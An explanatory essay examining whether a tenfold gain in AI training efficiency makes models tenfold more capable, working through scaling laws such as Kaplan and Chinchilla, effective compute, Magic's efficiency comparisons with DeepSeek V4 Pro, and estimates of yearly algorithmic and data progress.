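# Does a tenfold gain in AI training efficiency produce tenfold more capable AI?

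## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Training efficiency describes how much computation a developer needs to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that this amount falls several-fold every year, though the estimate is very uncertain. When a developer announces a method that does the same job with a tenth of the computation, people often conclude that AI is about to become ten times more capable.

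That conclusion has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, cutting the cost of training to a tenth makes AI ten times as capable. In the weak form, the same cut acts like a tenfold increase in computation, which raises ability by an amount that could be tiny or enormous and that only measurement can determine.

### How developers train and run a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and acts. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to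 the successful attempts. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and about four more operations when the training program computes the corrections. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small company that builds coding models, applies the formula to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. The model has about 49 billion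 active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 10^25 FLOP for its pretraining.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With logarithms in base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and one quarter gives two bits. The average penalty per token is the log-perplexity. Dividing the total penalty by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte, which lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

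Pretraining loss doesn't measure what post-training adds, which can be a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### What counts as a tenfold saving

A training bill can fall for three reasons: chips perform more operations per dollar, engineers use more of each chip's capacity, or researchers find better algorithms or data, so the model needs fewer operations. These factors multiply. If new chips perform twice as many operations per dollar, better engineering gets 1.25 times as much work from each chip, and a new method needs only a quarter of the operations, the bill falls by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 4 = 10. Only the factor of four is a compute efficiency gain, which is the factor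 by which a method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same result.

OpenAI drew this distinction in a 2020 analysis of image recognition. It found that by 2019 a newer design, EfficientNet, could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. Despite this 44-fold gain in efficiency, the EfficientNet model in that comparison was only about as accurate as AlexNet. Researchers measure an efficiency gain by holding ability constant, so they need a separate measurement to find how much ability would rise if a developer used the saved compute for a bigger training run.

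Better data counts towards the gain just as better algorithms do. If cleaner text lets a model reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the gain is tenfold. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the recent progress, so its essay uses the term "software progress" in preference to "algorithmic progress". Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* goes further and argues that models have barely improved at learning from a given amount of data, and that most of the progress has come from giving them more and better data.

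Efficiency gains are harder to measure when the training data comes from another model. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a second, usually larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual count leaves out the teacher's training, so this appears as a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. A developer could not use distillation to build a model thirty times beyond anything it had already trained, because there would be no teacher to learn from.

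With those qualifications, the standard way to express a saving is effective compute:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer has a compute budget of 10^25 FLOP and a new method that needs a tenth of the compute. If the developer keeps the budget unchanged, its effective compute is 10 × 10^25 = 10^26 FLOP, which is how much the old method would have needed to produce the same model. OpenAI compares this to adjusting for inflation, because a unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

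Some writers use "effective compute" more broadly. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* counts better chip technology and greater chip production as sources of effective compute, alongside better software. In Epoch AI's narrower sense, extra chips increase training compute but not the efficiency gain. Total effective compute can be the same under both definitions, but the narrower one separates discoveries about training from purchases of hardware.

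### Three shapes a return can take

The strong form of the claim assumes that ability is proportional to effective compute, so ten times the effective compute gives ten times the ability. Research on scaling mostly describes two other relationships.

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another: y = a × x^b. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^b, whatever value x starts from. Proportionality is the special case in which b equals 1. If loss followed a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.05 (a value picked for illustration), ten times the compute would reduce loss to 89% of its earlier level.

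With a logarithmic return, y = a + k × log10(x), so each tenfold increase in x adds the same amount, k, to y. Suppose a model scores 50 on some test and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. Doubling the score to 100 would take ten such increases, or ten billion times the compute.

How much a model appears to improve with ten times the training compute depends on the measure. Magic trained one model with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and another with about ten times as much. The larger model's loss was 4% lower on private computer code, 6% lower on recent research papers and 9% lower on worked solutions to maths problems. After a short course of reinforcement learning in maths, the smaller model solved 31% of competition problems at the first try and the larger model solved 72%. The gain looks very small when measured by loss and large when measured by problems solved, but it isn't tenfold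 on either measure. These are one company's figures on its own private tests, and the maths result covers a single subject.

### Who argues which form

No prominent researcher or company seems to have stated the strong form of the claim outright. Elon Musk came closest in a January 2026 podcast interview, when he argued that AI was "off by two orders of magnitude" in "intelligence density per gigabyte" of model file size. He attributed this potential hundredfold gain to algorithms alone, on the same computer (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He then factored in improving computers and predicted "a 10x improvement per year type thing" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

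Musk did not specify what improves tenfold, and density is a measure of efficiency, though a listener could easily take his remark for the strong form. A model with the same ability in a hundredth of the file size is a hundred times denser but no more capable. Other public talk of multiples has even less to do with efficiency. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*, reports Masayoshi Son's ambition to build AI 10,000 times smarter than a human, which is a goal for a future system and not a deduction from more efficient training. The strong form is best treated as a possible reading of such remarks, and it would be unfair to attribute it to anyone in particular.

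The weak form of the claim has many open defenders. Epoch AI's essay explains it using a plot of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole line to the left, so the same budget produces a more capable model. How much more capable depends on the slope of the line, which can't be worked out from the saving alone. Magic makes the commercial version of the argument, that better efficiency "means stronger models at all budgets", but doesn't say how much stronger.

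In a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", mainly training compute, data and inference compute. If that is right, each tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, and the strong form of the claim is false. Altman also holds that the social and economic value of each further increase in intelligence grows extremely fast. Someone could therefore accept the logarithm and still expect a tenfold gain in efficiency to matter enormously, but a tenfold rise in value is no evidence of a tenfold rise in ability.

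*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is unusual in putting numbers on the weak form. It starts from a future point at which AI already matches top human experts, and suggests that each further tenfold increase in effective compute might yield three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, on the scale of variation among people in one profession. That is a large improvement, but adding standard deviations is not the same as multiplying by ten. The essay attaches "huge error bars" to that figure, which rests partly on how far GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 in exams written for people.

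### Where the saving goes, and what has to hold

A developer with a cheaper method can train the same model for less, or train a better model for the same money. Magic first matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on its code test with a run that cost about $0.5 million, then spent about $4 million on a run with ten times the compute to get a better model.

A company can also use efficiency to make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing resources. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can generally close a tenfold gap, because the leaders can adopt most of the same improvements.

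The remaining use of a saving is to run models more. Altman told a SoftBank conference that if AI became ten times cheaper, people would want to use it "30 times as much or whatever" (The Japan Times, 2025). For that to happen, the saving has to lower the cost of inference, which a cheaper training method does not automatically do. More use means more work gets done, but the models may be no more capable than before.

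For a tenfold saving in pretraining to produce a model ten times as capable, then, all of the following have to be true:

1. The new method reaches the old result with a tenth of the training compute, after counting everything it relies on, including any teacher model.
2. The saving is still tenfold at the budget the developer actually has. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.
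3. The developer spends the saving on a stronger model, and does not pocket it or put it into serving more users.
4. Ten times the effective compute lowers loss appreciably.
5. Lower loss turns into ability at tasks that people care about.
6. Some scale of ability exists on which "ten times" means something, and the improvement on that scale is tenfold.

The weak form does not require the last condition, and the others need to hold only partly. For example, a saving that shrinks from tenfold to fourfold at large scale still produces some improvement. The strong form requires every condition to hold fully. Since there is no agreed unit of capability, it is unclear what observation would confirm the strong form.

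Efficiency gains in post-training work somewhat differently. o3 is more capable than GPT-4o with hardly any change in pretraining loss, so a method that cut the compute needed for reinforcement learning tenfold could raise ability without meeting the fourth condition. The method would still have to work at scale, and the developer would still have to use the saved compute to train a stronger model.

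## How much ten times the compute lowers prediction error

A tenfold efficiency gain gives a developer the model that the old method would have produced with ten times the compute. How much better that model predicts text depends on the slope of the curve relating prediction error, or loss, to compute. Researchers estimate the slope by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses. In the main fits for general text, ten times the compute lowers loss by 3% to 11%, and the larger figures come mostly from small models.

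### The 2020 law and the million-fold halving

The first scaling law for language models to have a wide influence came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when a developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

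C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11% fall. Halving the loss requires 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much, because (2^20)^0.050 = 2.

The philosopher Toby Ord builds an argument on this number in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In the 2020 charts, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a million-fold. The charts show this as a steady fall along a straight line because both axes are logarithmic, and automatic clipping and rescaling makes the line run from corner to corner whatever its slope. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that halving the loss again would take another million-fold increase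 in compute.

AI has improved quickly over time but slowly per unit of resources. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers loss by only 19%, yet the improvement from each model to the next was easy to see. Ord accepts that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its accuracy as measured by loss. His criticism is that accuracy improves little for the resources used.

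He also says that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, by roughly a factor of three each year on the estimate he uses, but change only the constant in front of the 20th power. If so, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers loss by the same 11% as ten times the compute, and lowering it by another 11% requires another tenfold gain.

Recent measurements mostly support him. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared several optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Their own optimiser was up to 1.4 times as compute-efficient as AdamW, the usual choice. But the exponent for the larger runs was almost the same for every optimiser, between 0.029 and 0.030, so the better ones shifted the curve but barely changed its slope.

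There are hints of exceptions. In their survey of earlier work, Ferbach and colleagues list a 2025 method for setting up models before training that raised the exponent from 0.051 to 0.056. At that rate, ten times the compute would lower prediction error by 12% instead of 11%. Ord allows that some future design could have much stronger returns to scale, and points out that people reach general intelligence without reading the entire internet.

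### A floor under the loss

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line would have to flatten out before loss reached zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain which name a novelist will give a character, or whether a writer will choose "big" or "large", so even a perfect model would have some loss. Researchers call this minimum the irreducible loss, or the floor. The rest is the reducible loss, which a better model could in principle remove.

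Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and arrived at:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the floor, the next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. These losses are calculated with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

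The team tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With these parameter and token counts, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.0835 and a data penalty of 0.1632, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

The team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The new model has 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.056 and its data penalty is 0.118, for a total loss of 1.865. Total loss has fallen by 3.7%, while the reducible part has fallen by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175.

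At a loss of 1.937 nats, the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions is, on average, about the same as in a choice among 6.9 equally likely options. Ten times the compute lowers the number of options to 6.5. At the floor it would be 5.4.

The constants in this formula turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding: the exponent on data should have been 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed. The corrected formula has a higher floor and steeper exponents:

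loss = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The worked example changes as follows.

| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 2022 formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.083 to 0.056 | 0.081 to 0.055 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 to 0.118 | 0.075 to 0.049 |
| Total loss | 1.937 to 1.865 | 1.974 to 1.921 |
| Fall in total loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Fall in reducible loss | 29% | 34% |

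Both laws are outdated as forecasts of what a current model will achieve, because data and methods have changed. Their broad shape has held up better. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement between the two laws to the small size of the 2020 models and to the OpenAI team's parameter count, which left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the 2022 advice on dividing compute between model size and data. The formula itself is more open to doubt, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical models predict the Chinchilla data with nearly half the error.

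### How much of the learnable part has gone

The obvious reply to Ord is that loss has a floor. If most of the loss is noise that no model could predict, total loss will hardly fall however much a model learns, and a 3.7% fall could reflect a great deal of progress. On the 2022 formula, no increase in compute, whether a million times or more, could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.937, because half of that is far below the floor. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times on the corrected fit, which is still a lot but far less than a million.

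This also explains why published exponents fall into two sets that seem to conflict. Ferbach and colleagues found that nearly all studies report an exponent close to 0.05 when they fit total loss without a floor, while the 2022 formula gives about 0.15 for the reducible part. They also read the points off OpenAI's published chart for GPT-4 and fitted them both ways, getting 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one.

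The Chinchilla curve bends on a logarithmic chart, so each further improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict. Ord counts this as even worse scaling, but a floor on the loss would produce the same bend. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* makes this point about scaling charts in general, and notes that leaving out the floor badly understates the exponent. Adding it nearly doubled the exponent for Pythia, a family of openly available models. Ord's reading is fair if total loss is what matters. But his 20th power is too pessimistic as a description of how fast models learn what there is to learn, for which the two Chinchilla fits give a power of about six.

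This reply relies on a floor that nobody can observe. Researchers estimate it by fitting a formula to training runs, and the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions. Ferbach and colleagues fitted one set of runs several times, with a different upper limit on the floor each time. The best fit had a floor of 0.013 and an exponent of 0.048 under a tight limit, and a floor of 1.046 and an exponent of 0.074 under a loose one. Within the range of the experiments, both formulas imply that ten times the compute lowers total loss by about 10%. But the reducible loss falls by about 10% with the low floor and 16% with the high one.

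A formula with two power-law terms fit the runs better than either, and put the floor at 0.106. The floor also changes with the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits with a floor of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and articles. So the percentages for total loss are more reliable than those for reducible loss, which depend on the estimated floor. A claim that a model has learned 80% of what it could learn from text also depends mostly on that estimate.

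Even for reducible loss, the return is less than proportional. If reducible loss fell in proportion to compute, ten times the compute would remove 90% of it, but in the Chinchilla fits it removes about 30%. Removing 90% would take roughly 400,000 times the compute on the corrected fit and about three million times on the original.

### Reading one curve sideways and downwards

In a September 2026 report, Magic claimed to pretrain models more than ten times as efficiently as open models. The report's results can support both a very large number and a very small one. The company used the same recipe to train models at four compute budgets, each about ten times the last, and measured their loss in bits per byte on text kept out of training.

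| Model | Order of compute (FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Worked maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 10^21 | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic | 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic | 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic | 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10^25 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 10^25 FLOP to reach a loss of 0.202 on private code. Magic's curve reaches the same loss at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 48 times less compute. Among Magic's own models, the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on private code from 0.202 to 0.194, a fall of 4%.

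Both readings are correct because they describe distances along different axes of one chart. Compute varies over many powers of ten, so people usually compare amounts of it as multiples. Loss varies much less, and a thousandfold increase in compute lowered Magic's loss on code only from 0.246 to 0.194. The same difference can therefore be described as "48 times" in compute or a few per cent in loss.

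The slope of the curve determines how much extra compute is needed to close a given gap in loss. If loss falls as compute to the power −b, a model whose loss is 4% too high needs 1.04^(1/b) times the compute to catch up. With b at 0.05, the value in the 2020 law, that is a factor of 2.2. Magic's last step implies a b of only about 0.018, which raises the factor to about ten. The flatter the curve, the larger the compute multiple for the same lead in loss. The figure of 48 is so large partly because extra compute now reduces loss so little.

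Suppose a developer used Magic's recipe with DeepSeek's compute budget, which is about 48 times what the recipe needs to match V4 Pro, or 1.7 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase lowered loss by 4%, as the last step did, loss on private code would be about 0.189, roughly 7% below V4 Pro's. If the recipe returned to the 9% per tenfold increase of its earlier steps, loss would be about 15% below V4 Pro's. These percentages don't measure how much better the model would perform on tasks.

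Magic's gains are also uneven. Three successive tenfold increases in compute lowered its loss on code by 0.024, 0.020 and then 0.008. Under a simple power law above a floor, each reduction would be smaller than the last by the same proportion, but these shrank by about a sixth and then by more than half. The recipe may be running into limits, or the largest run may have gone less well than it could have, and four points are too few to tell which. The share of reducible loss removed by the last tenfold increase also depends on the floor. It would be 8% if the floor for private code were 0.10, and 36% if it were 0.18.

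### One recipe, many multipliers

The multiplier of 48 applies to private code. Magic also compared its recipe with V4 Pro on research papers, split by subject, and the multiplier was 21 for mathematics, 29 for physics, 48 for engineering and 120 for computer science. It was 127 for worked solutions to maths problems.

The losses behind these numbers differ much less than the multipliers do. Magic's model at the 10^23 budget has a loss 3% lower than V4 Pro's on computer science papers and 4% higher on mathematics papers. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, that difference of six or seven percentage points becomes a nearly sixfold difference in the multiplier.

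The choice of data probably explains much of the spread. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and says it deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. It tracks multipliers in 167 domains to see how much each choice of data hurts results in other domains. A single efficiency figure for a recipe therefore applies to a particular mixture of text, and a rival with different customers could reasonably choose another.

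Magic's multiplier also depends on the model it is compared with. On the maths solutions, it is 127 against V4 Pro but only 15 against Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA. The lowest multiplier in any of Magic's charts for code, papers and maths solutions is 12, so its headline of "more than ten times" is cautious for those comparisons. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. Magic's multiplier against Kimi K2 on private code is 31. If those factors carry over to code, the multiplier falls to about 12 against Kimi K3 and 9 against Muse Spark.

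Some of the gap may also reflect a difference in aims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest training loss for a fixed budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, which costs more up front but makes the model cheaper to run. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its 33 trillion training tokens come to about 670 per parameter in use, or 21 per parameter in total. It isn't obvious which count the 20-token rule should apply to. But if DeepSeek did give up some training efficiency to make V4 Pro cheaper to run, a sideways comparison counts that sacrifice as part of Magic's efficiency gain.

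The figure of 48 needs little extrapolation, because Magic trained a model very close to the loss in question. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss become less reliable further beyond the training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other formulas that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these formulas to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. This is again because the curve is so flat that a slight difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute.

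That is also a reason for caution about Magic's estimate that matching its largest model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million. Magic's run cost about $4 million, and 48 times that is about $190 million, but this calculation assumes that the advantage holds at a loss V4 Pro never reached. Showing that efficiency gains stay as large when budgets grow would require separate evidence.

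### What the extra compute needs in data

Magic adds that its cost estimate ignores how much data exists. Ten times the compute and a tenfold efficiency gain give the same effective compute, but data availability is an important difference between them.

In the worked example, the extra compute went into a model 3.16 times as big, trained on 3.16 times as much text. Estimates of how much the data should grow vary. Under the 2020 law, data grows only 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Exponents from DeepSeek's own experiments, collected in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), imply growth of 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold, depending on the dataset. For V4 Pro, three times the data would mean about 100 trillion tokens.

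A developer who can't find more text can still use the compute to train a larger model, but loss will fall less. With Chinchilla's data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the 2022 formula predicts that a model ten times larger would lower loss by 2.3%, compared with 3.7% when data grows too. Even an infinitely large model would lower it by only 4.3%, because the penalty for limited data would remain. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training covered its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times, but Hoffmann and colleagues expected their results to hold across datasets only when training uses each text once.

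DeepSeek's latest models look like a case of this. The Decoder reports that the company trained the smaller V4 Flash on 32 trillion tokens, almost as many as V4 Pro, although V4 Pro uses nearly four times as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek therefore used about four times the compute to train V4 Pro, with hardly any extra text. On Magic's private code test, V4 Pro's loss is 2% lower than V4 Flash's.

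An efficiency gain may avoid the need for more text, depending on where it comes from. In the optimiser experiments, Ferbach and colleagues gave each model the same amount of text whichever optimiser they used, and the better optimisers still reached a lower loss. With gains of this kind, the model learns more from each token. Other methods only reduce the compute needed to process each token. A developer who wants to turn the saved compute into lower loss by the usual route must still find about three times as much text for each tenfold increase in compute. Magic credits its own gain to tens of changes in model design, optimiser, training objective and choice of data, which probably include both kinds.

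## How a tenfold saving is measured, and whether it holds at larger scale

A developer can measure an efficiency gain directly, by training models with both the old method and the new one. To estimate progress across the whole industry, researchers mostly rely on records of how much compute each released model took, when it came out and how well it scored. The two main ways to get a yearly rate from those records are both shaky, but both suggest that the compute needed for a given result falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more.

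### The cheapest model at each score

The simpler method is to choose a test score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. If the record was 10^24 FLOP one year and 10^23 the next, the compute required fell tenfold. Researchers can draw a line through several records from different dates and read the yearly rate from its slope.

The measured saving depends heavily on which score researchers pick. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to train a model to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, which is roughly a threefold fall per year. For 88% accuracy, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. That would be a fall of about 250,000-fold over a full year, which is too large to be a credible trend.

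Language models have the same problem, because few of them reach any given score and a trend line may rest on two or three points. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall about 240-million-fold (5^12) in a year. Errors in the compute figures also distort the trend, since outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most commercial models. An estimate that is far too low makes a model look like a new efficiency record, while one that is too high usually has no effect on the trend.

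Aaron Scher applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. The training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of about 60. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

### Fitting compute, date and score together

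The other method fits one formula to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training tokens count for more as the years pass:

loss = floor + A / (q_N × N)^α + B / (q_D × D)^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Their multipliers, q_N and q_D, grow exponentially with the calendar date, so a token in 2023 is as useful for training as several were in 2015. At the fitted growth rates, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of about three each year.

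Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score that combines results from 38 tests. Their formula is simpler:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's software, meaning its algorithms and data. The team first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

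This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family, with a k of 0.20, gives a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 family, with a k of 0.12, gives a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that extra compute appears to do less, so software has to account for more of the observed progress, and a given rise in capability corresponds to a larger multiple of compute. Multipliers are so large on a flat loss curve for the same reason.

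### What the estimates add up to

Epoch AI's 2026 review collects these results along with one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who also fitted a statistical model.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Fitted formula, pretraining only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest model at each score | 16 to 60 times (overall guess 20) | 2 to 200 |
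| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | Fitted formula | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), cross-check | Cheapest model at each score | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Fitted formula | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI (2026), best guess | Judgement, all training compute | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Scher's and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals around a personal judgement, the two threefold estimates have 95% intervals, and Ho and colleagues' ranges show the spread between model families or score levels.

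A tenfold saving is about one ordinary year of progress by Epoch AI's best guess, or about two years by the threefold-a-year estimate. A company that announces a tenfold gain over an older model may therefore only be keeping up with the field.

Epoch AI supports the rough order of magnitude with a comparison that uses neither method. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older training methods would have needed to reach the new score. The result implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

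But agreement between estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures of about three- or fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and argues that they describe different things. One is the yearly fall in the cost of running models, not training them.

### Some developers have better methods than others

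Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) assumed that software quality depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this rules out one company having better methods than another in the same year. Such differences matter because companies decide how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

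If companies with better methods also tend to use more data, the fitted formula will attribute some of the improvement from those methods to the data, and so understate software progress. But a company with better methods might instead be able to beat its rivals with a modest dataset, and not bother to gather more. The formula will then underestimate the value of data and overstate software progress. When Whitfill simulated both situations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, the formula gave 16.5% in the first and 93% in the second.

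Estimates of software progress may be too high. The exponent β in the formula is about 0.37 when researchers hold methods fixed and vary only the data, but about 0.04 when they fit the formula to released models. To get a yearly rate of software progress, researchers divide the improvement that comes with time by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the logarithmic growth rate nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce an estimated threefold yearly gain to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13 times.

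Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. Even so, Anson Ho, who was that paper's lead author and wrote Epoch AI's review, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The 2025 method partly avoids the problem by estimating the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe, but that limits it to 12 models.

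### How much of the saving comes from better data

If training efficiency improved tenfold every year, it would have risen roughly a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models' designs are not that different.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on heavily processed text, much of it machine-written, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new optimisers and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. But even reinforcement learning depends partly on earlier improvements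 in data, because a model has to succeed at some of its attempts before training can reinforce what worked.

The Dwarkesh Podcast tested the question directly in 2026. For *pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. The training runs used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The researchers could not compare the models by loss, because loss depends on the text, so they scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

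At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The measured gain from both together was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the roughly 44-fold gain expected if the two savings multiplied, so they evidently overlapped.

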